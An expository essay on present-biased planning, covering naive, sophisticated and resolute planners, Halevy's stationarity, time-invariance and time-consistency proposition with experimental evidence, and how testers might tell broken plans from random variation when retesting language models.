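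These results depend on there being only one activity. Suppose instead that the films on three Saturdays are worth 6, 11 and 21, and that the agent has two tickets and can use at most one a week. The sophisticated planner knows that if it uses a ticket in week 1, it will use the other in week 2, because 11 then is worth more to it than 21 a week later, which it discounts to 10.5. If it skips week 1, it has to use one ticket in each of the remaining weeks, so it skips week 1 and gets 32. The naive planner goes in week 1, intending to save its second ticket for week 3, but uses it in week 2 and gets 17.

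### Being wrong about one's own bias

Some agents fall between these extremes because they know they have a present bias but misjudge its size. Economists call this partial naivety. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) models it with two numbers, the agent's true β and the β it believes it has. A naive planner believes its β is 1, and a sophisticated planner believes the true value. The paper cites evidence that most people fall between the two and underestimate their bias.

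A small error about β may not change when the planner acts. If the report-writer's true β is 0.5 but it believes 0.6, it still predicts that it would put the report off in week 3, since 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 is less than 8, so it writes in week 2, like the sophisticated planner. If it believes 0.7, it predicts that it would write in week 3, since 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 is more than 8. In week 2 it then compares 5 with 0.5 × 8 = 4 and waits, and it ends up incurring 13, like the naive planner.

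A mistaken belief between these two values can lead to the best result of all. An agent that believes the value is 0.62 predicts that it would write the report in week 3 (8 against 8.06 for waiting) and that in week 2 it would wait for week 3 (5 against 4.96). From week 1, waiting therefore looks like a cost of 4, so the agent writes the report at once for 3.

An agent might correct its belief by reasoning about its own behaviour. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes a naive agent that works out what it would actually do, chooses its best response to that, and repeats. For the report, this takes two rounds. The naive planner first realises that it would put the report off until week 4, which makes writing in week 1 look best. It then realises that in week 2 it would write rather than wait for week 4, so it can safely skip week 1, which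 is the sophisticated plan. But people may not learn so neatly. O'Donoghue and Rabin remark that someone can know they tend to be too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

### What reveals the type

The planners differ in what they predict about themselves. Suppose a tester asks each ticket-holder in week 1 what it would do if it still had the ticket in week 3. The naive and resolute planners both say they would wait, and the sophisticated planner says it would go. These first two also behave identically in weeks 1 and 2, so the tester can't learn which of them was right until week 3.

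They also differ in how much they would give up for commitment, a way to bind their later choices. In week 1, the sophisticated ticket-holder would give up as much as 3.5, the difference between 6.5 and 3, to bind itself to the last film. The naive and resolute planners would give up nothing because both expect to wait anyway, though only the resolute planner will. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore treat the use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that people are at least partly sophisticated.

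Refusing to pay for commitment is weaker evidence, as the report-writer example shows. In week 1 the sophisticated planner expects to write in week 2, which is the option it likes best in week 1, so it has no use for commitment either. A tester who offered it a binding deadline in week 1 could mistake it for a naive planner, although in week 0 it would have paid up to 1 to bind itself to writing in week 1.

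A resolute planner and an agent without present bias give the same answers to these questions about the ticket. To tell them apart, the tester can put each in week 3 with a ticket and no earlier plan. The unbiased agent still waits for the 13, but the resolute planner has no plan to keep, so it takes the 8.

Without such questions, an agent's type and even the bias itself can be hard to infer. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) assume that agents are sophisticated and try to estimate β and δ from their ordinary choices, but can precisely estimate only the product, not each separately, because the two affect those choices in nearly the same way. They suggest looking instead at preference reversals and at people's willingness to restrict their own future options.

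### How costly planning can become

In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) ask how badly a present-biased agent can do on any project. They represent a project as a graph in which nodes are stages of progress and arrows are steps that require effort. At each node, the agent counts the effort of its next step in full and multiplies the effort of all later steps by β. A naive agent finds the path that seems to require the least effort, takes one step along it and then recalculates.

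Kleinberg and Oren's worst case is a harsher version of the report example. At every stage the agent can either finish or postpone at no immediate cost, but each postponement multiplies the cost of finishing by slightly less than 1/β. With β = 1/2 and a factor of 1.9, finishing costs 1 now or 1.9 at the next stage, which the naive agent discounts to 0.95, so it postpones. The ratio is the same at every stage, so the agent keeps postponing, and after ten postponements finishing costs 613. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any large project on which naive planning is exponentially costly must contain a large structure of this kind. *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (2023) gives an upper limit on the naive agent's cost of (1/β)ⁿ times the lowest possible cost, where n is the size of the graph.

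Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan prove that a sophisticated planner's total cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible, however large the project. Their proof multiplies present costs by b = 1/β and leaves future costs unchanged, which gives the same choices as multiplying future costs by β. Suppose the lowest-cost path costs c for the first step and r for the rest, and that the agent's cost from the next node on is at most b × r. To the agent, taking that first step then appears to cost at most b × c + b × r. The option it chooses appears no more costly, and the real cost of that option is never higher than it appears. The same argument, repeated backward from the end of the project, shows that the limit holds at every node.

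On some projects, a sophisticated planner can still pay almost 1/β times as much as a naive one. Suppose route A costs 100 immediately and then 1, or 1.9 if the agent postpones the final step. Route B costs nothing immediately and 201.8 later. With β = 1/2, the naive planner puts the cost of A at 100.5 and of B at 100.9. It takes A, postpones the final step and pays 101.9. The sophisticated planner foresees the postponement and puts the cost of A at 100.95, so it takes B and pays 201.8, about 100 more than the naive planner, to avoid a postponement that would have added 0.9.

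Being only partly naive offers little protection in the worst case. Kleinberg and colleagues show that an agent that underestimates its present bias even slightly can incur exponentially more than the lowest possible cost. One that overestimates its bias incurs at most 1/β times the lowest cost, where β is the bias parameter it believes it has. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) adds a sunk-cost bias, a reluctance to give up after spending a lot. An agent that foresees its present bias but not its sunk-cost bias can incur an exponentially large cost before abandoning the project. These are all worst cases for a fixed bias. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, 2016) lets the bias vary randomly from step to step, and finds that the worst-case cost ratio is exponential for some distributions and constant for others.

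A naive planner that is free to quit may start a project and then abandon it. In one of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a project has two steps, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, and a reward of 7 for finishing. The agent has β = 1/2, so it halves future effort and rewards. At the start, the project seems to take 3 units of effort (1 now plus half of 4) for a reward worth 3.5, so the agent begins. At the second step, the effort counts in full as 4, which is more than 3.5, so the agent quits. A sophisticated planner would not have begun, because it would have foreseen that it would quit.

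A sophisticated planner may, however, turn down a project because the pay is too high. Suppose the first stage costs 3, and the agent can then finish for 3 or postpone and finish for 5. With β = 1/2 and a reward of 9, the agent knows that if it postponed, it wouldn't finish, because the cost of 5 would exceed the 4.5 at which it would then value the reward. It therefore won't postpone. At the start, it values the project's cost at 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, which the reward just covers, so it accepts. With a reward of 10, it would be willing to finish for 5, so it predicts that it will postpone. The cost is now 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 for a reward worth 5, so it refuses. With a reward of 11, it accepts again because the reward is worth 5.5.

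When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, naive planning has the better guarantee. A naive planner always gets at least β times the best possible total, while a sophisticated planner can get an exponentially small share of it. Suppose a treat is worth 1 now and grows by a factor of 1.9 at each of ten further stages. The sophisticated planner takes it immediately and gets 1, while the naive planner waits until the second-to-last stage and gets 323 out of a possible 613.

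Commitment can prevent much of this loss. If the sophisticated planner could remove the option of taking the treat at the second-to-last stage, it would wait for the 613. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any project with n > 1/β nodes and any k > 2, removing a fraction 2/k of the steps can guarantee at least 1/nᵏ of the best total. The possible loss then no longer grows exponentially with the size of the project, but the guarantee is weak. With 100 nodes and a tenth of the steps removed, k is 20 and the guaranteed share is negligible. Adding shortcuts that carry no reward of their own works better. It guarantees at least β/n of the best total, which is 1/200 for a project of that size with β = 1/2.

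Naive planners benefit from restrictions too, though they wouldn't ask for them. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 1/2 who has to complete two projects in a three-week course. A week with no project costs 1, a week with one costs 4 and a week with both costs 9. Passing the course is worth 16. After an idle first week, doing both projects in week three seems to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, against 4 + 2 = 6 for doing one in each remaining week, so the student waits. In week three the cost of 9 exceeds the discounted reward of 8, and the student drops out. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week two, the student finishes the course. However, *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) shows that calculating the fewest changes needed to steer a naive agent through required steps is computationally hard, even for some simply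 structured projects.

### Is it rational to be resolute?

The resolute ticket-holder gets 13 without having to pay for commitment, while the others, with the same preferences, get 8 and 3. Cases like this lead McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier to reject the view that rationality means choosing the best action at each node. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves its concerns best, and that this sometimes means sticking to a plan.

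The objection is that the resolute planner acts against its present preference. In week 3 it gives up a film worth 8 for one it now values at 6.5. An agent with the same preferences and no plan would have the same options and take the film worth 8. It is hard to see why a decision made two weeks ago should make that film a worse choice. It may well be useful to be an agent that keeps its plans, but this doesn't show that it is rational to keep them in every case.

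Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle strengthens the objection. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. If you had the intention, the money arrives in the morning, so drinking in the afternoon gains you nothing. But if you know that you won't drink, you can't sincerely intend to. Gauthier and McClennen accept that a rational person who did well to adopt the plan would drink. Many philosophers see this as a reason to reject their view.

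The two cases differ in what keeping the plan achieves. By passing up the 8 in week 3, the agent gets the 13, and in week 4 it will be glad it waited. Drinking the toxin only makes the agent ill for a day. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that planners are under a general rational pressure to stick to a plan that has no problem, and that a planner should consider how it will see things when the plan ends. His test of later regret supports waiting for the last film, but it gives no reason to drink the toxin.

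This more limited kind of resoluteness is easier to defend. The agent ranks the plan to wait highest in weeks 1, 2 and 4, and ranks it lower only in week 3. If the agent regards its week 3 preference as a passing distortion, it has a good reason not to act on it. This argument won't convince someone who thinks only an agent's current preference counts when it acts. That person would say the agent has to choose in week 3, so its preferences in other weeks are irrelevant.

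Bratman later suggests that the agent may instead be under rational pressure to change its preference. If it came to prefer waiting in week 3, it would no longer be acting against its preference, and its ranking on that choice would be dynamically consistent. An observer who saw only the choice could not tell this agent from a resolute one.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are needed in many cases of temptation. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web can always surf for one more second and still finish the memo, but has to stop at some point. On their view, the person only needs to stop in time to finish, whether or not they decided in advance when to stop.

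A resolute planner also keeps any flaws in its plan. The report-writer that planned in week 1 loses 5, because the bias had already affected its choice of plan, while one that planned a week earlier loses only 3. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* points out that carrying out an earlier commitment requires memory, so a language model can be resolute only in a session that has a record of its plan.

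## Why neither property implies the other

One counterexample in each direction is enough to show that neither property implies the other. A hypothetical agent could give the same answer in every session and break every plan, while another could change its answer between sessions and keep every plan.

### Four agents

Suppose a tester runs many four-week sessions with an agent. In week zero of each session, the agent states whether it plans to take $100 in week four or $110 in week five. In week four, having learned nothing relevant since, it chooses between $100 immediately and $110 a week later. Retest agreement is the chance that the agent states the same plan in two sessions. The share of plans kept is the share of sessions in which the agent's choice in week four matches its plan.

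The first agent, a steady discounter, multiplies value by 0.95 for each week of delay in every session. It plans to wait and then follows that plan.

The second example is the present-biased agent from earlier, which has β = 0.7 and δ = 1 in every session. It plans to wait but then takes the $100.

The third is a changeable discounter. At the start of each session it draws a weekly factor of 0.95 or 0.90, with equal probability, and keeps it until the session ends. It plans to wait if the factor is 0.95 and to take the $100 if the factor is 0.90, and it follows its plan in both cases.

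The fourth has a present bias of β = 0.7 in every session but draws a new δ each time, either 1 or 0.9. With δ = 1, it plans to wait but then takes the $100 instead. With δ = 0.9, it plans from the start to take the $100 and does so.

| Agent | Plan in week 0 | Choice in week 4 | Retest agreement | Plans kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady discounter | wait | wait | 100% | 100% |
| Steady present-biased agent | wait | $100 | 100% | 0% |
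| Changeable discounter | wait or $100, half each | as planned | 50% | 100% |
| Changeable present-biased agent | wait or $100, half each | $100 | 50% | 50% |

The last agent keeps half its plans only because a present bias can't make it abandon a plan to take the earlier money. Suppose that in its δ = 0.9 sessions it instead gave delayed payments extra weight, with β = 1.2. It would still plan to take the $100, but on payday it would value the $110 at 118.8 and wait. It would break every plan while its retest agreement stayed at 50%, so neither figure limits the other.

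A language model could resemble the changeable discounter if its first reply varied at random and then, as Lin describes, made later replies more likely to agree with it.

### Changing an answer to keep a plan

The changeable discounter's answers vary for no reason. An agent can also change its answer for a good reason while keeping its plan.

Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all, and its user again has rent due in week four, this time with a $20 late fee. In week zero the agent picks $100 in week four over $110 in week five, because the earlier payment also saves the fee and is therefore worth $120. A week later the tester asks the same question in the same words, but the payments would now arrive in weeks five and six. Both would come too late for the rent, so the agent picks the $110. It gives the same answer in weeks two, three and four.

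A tester who compared week zero with week four would find no agreement. Yet in every week from zero to four, the agent ranks $100 in week four above $110 in week five, and on payday it takes the $100 as planned. The steady present-biased agent, by contrast, has perfect agreement but keeps no plans.

The question's wording stays the same each week, but "in four weeks" refers to a different date each time. If the tester had named the dates, the agent would have given the same answer throughout. Anyone who designs a retest over several weeks therefore has to decide whether to keep the delays or the dates fixed.

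### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines three properties that separate these cases. Let R(j; a, b) be the ranking that an agent makes in week j of $100 in week a against $110 in week b. For any shift of s weeks, the properties are:

- Stationarity: R(j; a, b) = R(j; a + s, b + s). The payments move and the moment of judgement stays where it is.
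- Time invariance: R(j; a, b) = R(j + s; a + s, b + s). The payments and the moment of judgement move together, so the delays stay the same.
- Time consistency: R(j; a, b) = R(j + s; a, b). The moment of judgement moves and the payments keep their dates.

The weekly question from the opening example tests time invariance, because it compares R(0; 4, 5) with R(1; 5, 6), R(2; 6, 7) and so on. Keeping a plan depends on time consistency, which here means that R(0; 4, 5) equals R(4; 4, 5). Stationarity involves only one moment of judgement. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced it in 1960. *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) notes that he later pointed out that stationarity does not imply anything about how the agent will rank the same options one period on.

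Halevy proves that if any two of the properties hold for all payments and dates, the third does too. Each part of the proof takes two substitutions. He defines the properties using payments that the agent finds equally good, but the same steps work for rankings.

1. Stationarity and time invariance imply time consistency. By time invariance R(j; a, b) = R(j + s; a + s, b + s), and by stationarity this equals R(j + s; a, b).
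2. Stationarity and time consistency imply time invariance. By stationarity R(j; a, b) = R(j; a + s, b + s), and by time consistency this equals R(j + s; a + s, b + s).
3. Time invariance and time consistency imply stationarity. By time invariance R(j; a, b) = R(j + s; a + s, b + s), and by time consistency this equals R(j; a + s, b + s).

An agent whose preferences are time invariant but not stationary must therefore be time inconsistent. In week zero, for example, the steady present-biased agent would take $100 immediately over $110 in a week, but it would wait for the $110 if both payments were four weeks later. Because its preferences are time invariant, it will also take an immediate $100 in week four, breaking its plan to wait. If its present bias had faded by then, it might have kept the plan.

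The agent with rent to pay lacks both of the other properties, but the two failures offset each other, so it is time consistent. In week zero, it prefers $110 in a week to $100 immediately, because either payment would come in time for the rent, but it prefers $100 in four weeks to $110 in five. A tester who saw these answers and assumed time invariance would wrongly predict that in week four the agent will wait for the $110.

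The changeable discounter is stationary and consistent, and its answers vary between sessions. This doesn't contradict the proposition, which concerns one sequence of rankings at a time. Within a session, the discounter's ranking doesn't depend on the date, so it is time invariant there, as the proposition requires.

### An agent that acts for two people

An unchanging rule can also produce broken plans when nobody has a present bias. Millner and Heal consider a planner that chooses for a group by adding up its members' values. Each member discounts exponentially, and so has all three properties, but at a different rate. If more than one member's values count in the sum, the planner can be time consistent or time invariant, but not both.

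Suppose an AI agent chooses on behalf of two business partners and gives them equal weight. One doesn't discount, and the other multiplies value by 0.8 for each week of delay. In week zero, the average value of $100 in week four is 70.5 and that of $110 in week five is 73.0, so the agent plans to wait. In week four the values are 100 and 99, so it takes the $100. The plan changes because the impatient partner discounts both payments heavily in week zero, which lets the patient partner's preference for waiting prevail. By week four the payments are close enough that the impatient partner's preference for the $100 outweighs the patient partner's preference for the $110.

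To keep its plan, the agent would have to multiply the ratio of the impatient partner's weight to the other's by 0.8 every week. By week four the weights would be about 29% and 71%, and the agent would value the $110 at 103.6 and wait. But its answer to "$100 now or $110 in a week" would change from $100 in week zero to $110 in week four. A tester who saw only that change might think the agent was unreliable.

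Millner and Heal argue that the members' own preferences don't settle which property the planner should give up. They imagine twins who split an inheritance equally at 60, after which one spends freely and the other saves. A time-invariant planner who returned ten years later would ignore the past and split the remaining money equally, taking some from the twin who saved. Most people would find this unfair, and Millner and Heal conclude that time consistency usually suits a fixed group better. Time invariance may be the better description where one group replaces another, as when each generation decides how much oil to extract from a national reserve.

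### Three choice lists

Halevy measured all three properties in first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who already had to attend a weekly tutorial. Each student completed three lists of twelve choices between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later.

- List 1, completed in week zero, offered $100 immediately or the other amount in one week.
- List 2, also completed in week zero, offered $100 in four weeks or the other amount in five.
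- List 2.1, completed in week four, offered $100 immediately or the other amount in one week.

Halevy recorded the amount at which each student switched to waiting. Equal switching points on Lists 1 and 2 indicate stationarity, equal points on Lists 1 and 2.1 indicate time invariance, and equal points on Lists 2 and 2.1 indicate time consistency.

The main experiment had usable data from 117 participants. Their choices on Lists 2 and 2.1 were equally likely to count, and in week four they couldn't look at their old answers. Students might still have repeated an answer to hedge against this lottery. To check, Halevy ran a second version with 59 students and a five-week gap, in which only the later choices counted and the students didn't know in advance what those choices would be.

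Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, made the same three comparisons with 240 adults from farming households in rural Nigeria. Participants divided ten vouchers between a sooner date and a date one month after it. Later vouchers were worth 200 naira each, and sooner ones were worth between 100 and 200. At the start, participants made one division between the next day and a month later, and another between dates two and three months away. Two months later, just before the sooner payment in the second division came due, they could revise that division.

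| Pattern of choices | Halevy, main (117) | Halevy, second version (59) | Janssens and colleagues (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary and time consistent | 35% | 37% | 37% |
| Time consistent only | 13% | 5% | 19% |
| Stationary only | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 31% | 37% | 24% |

Halevy concludes that at least half of the students were time consistent, that three-quarters of these were also stationary, and that about half of the inconsistent students were stationary. The figures depend on how strictly one compares the lists. In the main group, 48% were consistent if switching points have to match exactly, as in the table, and 60% were if the points may differ by one dollar, because a student could have been indifferent at that line. Among the inconsistent students, 41% were stationary under the strict comparison and 51% under the looser one. In the second version, these two shares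 were lower, at 35% and 38%.

Few students had stable, present-biased preferences that led them to reverse their choices. On the strict reading, only 3 of the 117 and 5 of the 59 had time-invariant preferences that favoured immediate payment and led to a reversal. In Nigeria, 10% of participants violated both stationarity and time consistency in the direction of present bias, but that figure includes people whose choices also varied with the date.

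The students who were consistent but not stationary are more like the agent with rent to pay, because they may have expected their circumstances to change. Halevy suggests that some didn't trust the experimenter at first. They would want $100 immediately in week zero, but if the experimenter was still there in week four, they would be willing to wait another week. Others may have expected to miss tutorials late in the term. An earlier $10 experiment, described in Halevy (2015), *Supplement to "Time Consistency"*, slightly supports the first explanation. The pattern appeared in 4 of 28 students who took part first and in none of 30 who started a week later.

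Although neither property implies the other, the two tended to occur together among Halevy's students. In the main experiment, 77% of the students with time-invariant choices were also time consistent, compared with 23% of the others. Part of this association comes from the method, since both comparisons use List 2.1 and one careless answer there makes a student fail both. Still, an employer who knew that a student's answers repeated would have had some reason to expect the student to keep plans. A customer using a language model would need separate evidence that the two properties go together in such models.

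People who discount at a constant rate in one sitting can still change their preferences later. In *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024) gave 413 Danish adults choices between dated payments in 2009 and did the same with 182 of them in 2010. They corrected their estimates for who agreed to take part and who came back. In 2009 the average β was 1.002, which is no sign of present bias. By 2010 the average annual discount rate had fallen from 10.9% to 7.5%, and the average β was 0.989. They reject both time invariance and time consistency for the population. Allowing for small differences, they estimate that 67% of Danes discounted at a constant rate in 2009, but that only 28% had stable time preferences and 32% were time consistent.

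Halevy's proposition applies to properties that hold exactly, and a statistical test can't establish that they do. When Harrison and colleagues left out their corrections, tests at the 5% level did not reject constant discounting in 2010 and narrowly did not reject stability. If both properties had held exactly, time consistency would have followed, but the direct test rejected it (p = 0.009).

### Plans that outlast a session

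All four invented agents made their plan and reached payday in the same session. If the changeable discounter had to carry out its plan from notes in a new session, it would draw a new weekly factor and keep the plan only if the two draws matched. For an agent like this with no present bias, the share of plans kept would equal retest agreement, here 50%. So when a plan spans two sessions, unstable preferences lead to broken plans, unless the later session is resolute and follows the notes anyway. Stable preferences still do not guarantee kept plans, because the steady present-biased agent has perfect retest agreement and keeps no plans. The two properties are fully independent only for plans made and carried out within one session.

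An agent whose preferences change can still keep its plan if it foresees the change. The agent with rent to pay also ranks payments differently from week to week, but it knew about the rent when it made its plan. Janssens and colleagues apply this distinction to people who can't easily borrow. People who expect to be short of cash can be expected to plan for it and keep the plan, though their preferences won't look stationary. If the shortage is unexpected, they can be expected to break a plan that had shown no sign of trouble.

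The Nigerian data support the second prediction better than the first. Janssens and colleagues found that, of the participants who had little access to credit and had lost more than 80% of their wealth between the two rounds, 47% shifted vouchers to the sooner date after making stationary choices in the first round, compared with 18% of the other participants. The evidence on expected shortages was in the predicted direction but wasn't statistically significant. The enumerators also showed participants their earlier division before asking whether they wanted to change it, which may have made some reluctant to change it.

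Losing most of one's savings is clearly a relevant surprise, so revising a plan afterwards isn't inconsistent. Halevy's method and that of Janssens and colleagues would both classify it as inconsistent, however. A random change of taste is harder to classify. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, treat it as something the agent learns. They discuss an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which about half of participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% chose one on the day.

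Time-consistent people could show a similar shift. In Strack and Taubinsky's example, a person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull on the day, which would make the healthy snack better by 5, and an 80% chance of a normal appetite, which would make the unhealthy one better by 1. In advance, the person picks the healthy snack because it is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on average. On the day, they switch 80% of the time, although they never change their mind about which snack suits which appetite.

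We could also describe the changeable discounter as an agent that learns its tastes when a session opens. That description doesn't fit the steady present-biased agent, because it reverses its ranking every time. A firm that passes a job from one session to the next may not care whether the description is right for the changeable discounter, since half of that agent's plans fail either way.

### Does the proposition assume too much?

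The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, objects that time invariance is a much stronger assumption than it appears, because it requires more than stable basic preferences. For example, someone might like an occasional glass of wine but not on two days in a row. They had none yesterday and won't have any tomorrow, so they would like a glass today. But they know they will have one in nine days, so they would rather not have one in ten.

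These preferences aren't stationary, because moving the choice ten days later reverses it. They are time consistent, because on day ten the person will still prefer to go without. By Halevy's proposition they can't be time invariant, and the person does want wine today but won't want any when day ten comes. Yet the person's basic taste, for wine now and then, is the same on both days, and only the surrounding days differ.

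Schwarz concludes that Halevy tacitly assumes separability, the assumption that the value of getting something on one date doesn't depend on what the agent gets on other dates. Halevy states in a footnote that the paper doesn't assume this, which Schwarz says is false. Schwarz argues that time invariance and time consistency would no longer imply stationarity if the definition of time invariance took account of everything the agent has had and will have.

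The proof doesn't use separability. It only substitutes one ranking for another, and it works for any set of rankings of dated payments. Schwarz's objection concerns what the word "invariance" suggests. This is easier to see in Millner and Heal's version of the definitions, because it lets an agent's ranking depend on its whole history of consumption. They note that time invariance then rules out any influence of that history. Under their definitions, the wine drinker isn't time invariant, and the proposition still holds.

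The objection does rule out a careless use of the proposition. A tester can't infer time invariance from unchanged tastes and then treat a failure of stationarity as proof that the agent will break its plans. The agent may be like the wine drinker or the one with rent to pay. The objection doesn't apply to the steady present-biased agent, because its circumstances are the same every week and only the distance to the payments changes.

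### Retesting a model without a clock

People usually know roughly how much time has passed, but a language model may lack this information. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model waiting for input as in "temporal isolation". Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, explains that a model observes tokens, not elapsed time, though a developer can put a timestamp in its instructions.

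Suppose a tester asks the weekly question in fresh sessions, with no date in the prompt. The model then receives the same text in week four as in week zero. Unless its weights or the surrounding software have changed, any difference between its answers is random variation, and the model will appear time invariant whatever its preferences are. This is an inference from how models work, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

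If the inference is right, Halevy's proposition gives testers a shortcut. For a model without a clock, time invariance holds automatically across fresh sessions, so time consistency and stationarity are equivalent. The tester can ask "$100 now or $110 in a week" and "$100 in four weeks or $110 in five" on the same afternoon. If the model reliably takes the $100 in the first case and waits in the second, a fresh session four weeks later will contradict the earlier plan, and the tester doesn't have to wait to find out. This shortcut is unreliable with people. In Halevy's main experiment, it would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students, since 25 were stationary but inconsistent and 15 were consistent but not stationary.

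The shortcut doesn't extend to a session that stays open until payday, because the model then has its own plan in the transcript.

A proper test of time invariance changes the date given to the model while keeping the delays the same, for example by stating that today is 1 March in one prompt and 29 March in another. Even then, a steady answer may only mean that the model ignored the date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would look up information again when enough time had passed for it to change. Without timestamps, the models matched human judgements about as often as random guessing would. With timestamps, none scored above 65%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Newer models may do better. A tester can check whether a model uses the date by adding the rent, due on 29 March, to the prompt. A model that uses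 the date should choose $100 in four weeks when today is 1 March and $110 in five weeks when today is 29 March. If it gives the same answer on both dates, it is probably ignoring the date, and its steady answers without the rent are not evidence of time invariance.

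## Telling a broken plan from random variation

A language model that plans to wait for the $110 and then takes the $100 may have reversed its ranking, or it may just have sampled an unlikely token. To tell which, a tester needs many runs and needs to know how often plans and choices would differ by chance.

### How often a consistent model seems to break its plan

Let p be the probability that a model picks "wait" when asked in advance, and q the probability that it picks "wait" on payday. If the two answers come from independent draws, then

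share of pairs that switch to the $100 = p × (1 − q)

share of pairs that switch to waiting = (1 − p) × q

Suppose p and q are both 0.8. Payday doesn't change this model's choice probabilities, yet the model switches to the $100 in 16% of pairs and to waiting in another 16%. Its plan and its choice therefore differ in 32% of pairs, as often as two answers to the advance question would. The table compares this model with three whose choice probabilities do change at payday.

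| p in advance | q on payday | Switch to $100 | Switch to waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 56% | 6% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 4% | 19% | 23% |

The baseline for the total is the retest rate, which is how often two answers to the advance question differ. In the second row, the total is nearly twice the baseline of 32%. But the total can mislead when a model splits evenly in advance, because its baseline is 50% and its total stays at 50% however much its choice changes on payday. The total can also fall below the baseline, as in the last row, where the model chooses to wait more often on payday than it does in advance.

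The difference between the share of pairs that mismatch in one direction and the share that mismatch in the other doesn't have this problem. It equals p − q, the change in the choice probability, even if the draws aren't independent. With 100 pairs and 32 mismatches, chance alone produces a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about one time in five. It would almost never produce a split of 56 to 6.

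An imbalance can also come from a preference that has weakened without reversing. If q is 0.6, the model switches to the $100 more often than to waiting, but it still prefers to wait in most runs. For a reversal, p has to be above one half and q below it.

The comparison also needs a choice where mistakes can go in either direction. Suppose a model has to decide at each of 20 steps whether to keep waiting or take the money, and takes it by mistake 1% of the time. Taking the money ends the task, so a later mistake can't cancel an earlier one, and 18% of runs end early (1 − 0.99²⁰). Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran such a 20-step task on eight models and report that 17.6% of runs ended early. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, since over a third of those runs ended at the first step. The models also never stated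 a plan, so the early endings don't show that any of them broke one.

### What a change of mind can prove

Economists have often treated a systematic shift in people's choices in one direction as proof of time inconsistency. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* give the usual reasoning that random changes of taste should go both ways. In their example, 60% of thirsty people chose juice immediately over twice as much five minutes later, but only 30% chose the smaller amount when both options were delayed by another 20 minutes. The notes then cite Strack and Taubinsky for an objection.

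Their objection is that people may learn something between the two choices, and that what they learn can push most of them the same way. Recall their snack example, where a person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull on the day and would then much prefer the healthy snack. Suppose that 38% of a group don't know in advance how they will feel, and that the other 62% do. Everyone who doesn't know picks the healthy snack as a precaution, and so do the fifth of the others who know they will be overfull. Half the group therefore picks the healthy snack in advance, but only 20% want it on the day. About 30% of the group switches to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, although everyone is time consistent. (The 2022 working paper puts the switchers at 38%, but that is the share who didn't know, and a fifth of them keep their choice.)

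Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version of this. Their agent ranks some options in advance, may then learn something, and ranks them again. The options lie along a line, such as amounts of work, and the agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite. Any choice between two options meets this condition. If the tester sees both rankings but not how strongly the agent holds them, the tester can rule out a time-consistent agent only if, for some pair of options, the later ranking contradicts the earlier one every time. In the published version, they call this a "sure direct preference reversal". They know of no study of revised choices that has found one.

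This is because a plan can be right on average and wrong in most cases, as with the snacks. Suppose an agent plans to wait but takes the $100 in 99% of cases, where taking it is better by 1. The plan still makes sense if waiting is better by more than 99 in the other 1%. We can rule out this justification only if the agent switches every time, because then there are no cases left where waiting could be better.

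Estimates of present bias have the same weakness. In an example based on real experiments, Strack and Taubinsky imagine people who plan to do half of a task on the first of two days, then choose on that day to do 45% of it on average. Under a single assumption about how unpleasant extra work becomes, these choices imply a β anywhere from 0.56 (a strong present bias) to 1.53 (extra weight on the future), depending on what people learned and when.

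If a stable bias caused people's revisions, the same people should revise in the same way when the experiment is repeated. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger studied food choices and found a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 between revisions in two rounds, so stable differences explain 4% to 11% of the variation in revisions. Strack and Taubinsky studied how people divided up unpleasant work and estimated that stable differences explain no more than about 2%.

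### Assumptions that make the test work again

The tester can learn more by measuring how strongly the agent prefers one option to the other. In Strack and Taubinsky's example, a person would give up $1 in advance to get the healthy snack. On the day, there is a 20% chance the person would pay $5 to get it and an 80% chance they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy one instead, so the healthy snack is worth only $0.20 more than the unhealthy one on average. A time-consistent person would value the difference the same on average both times, so the fall from $1 to $0.20 is a real inconsistency.

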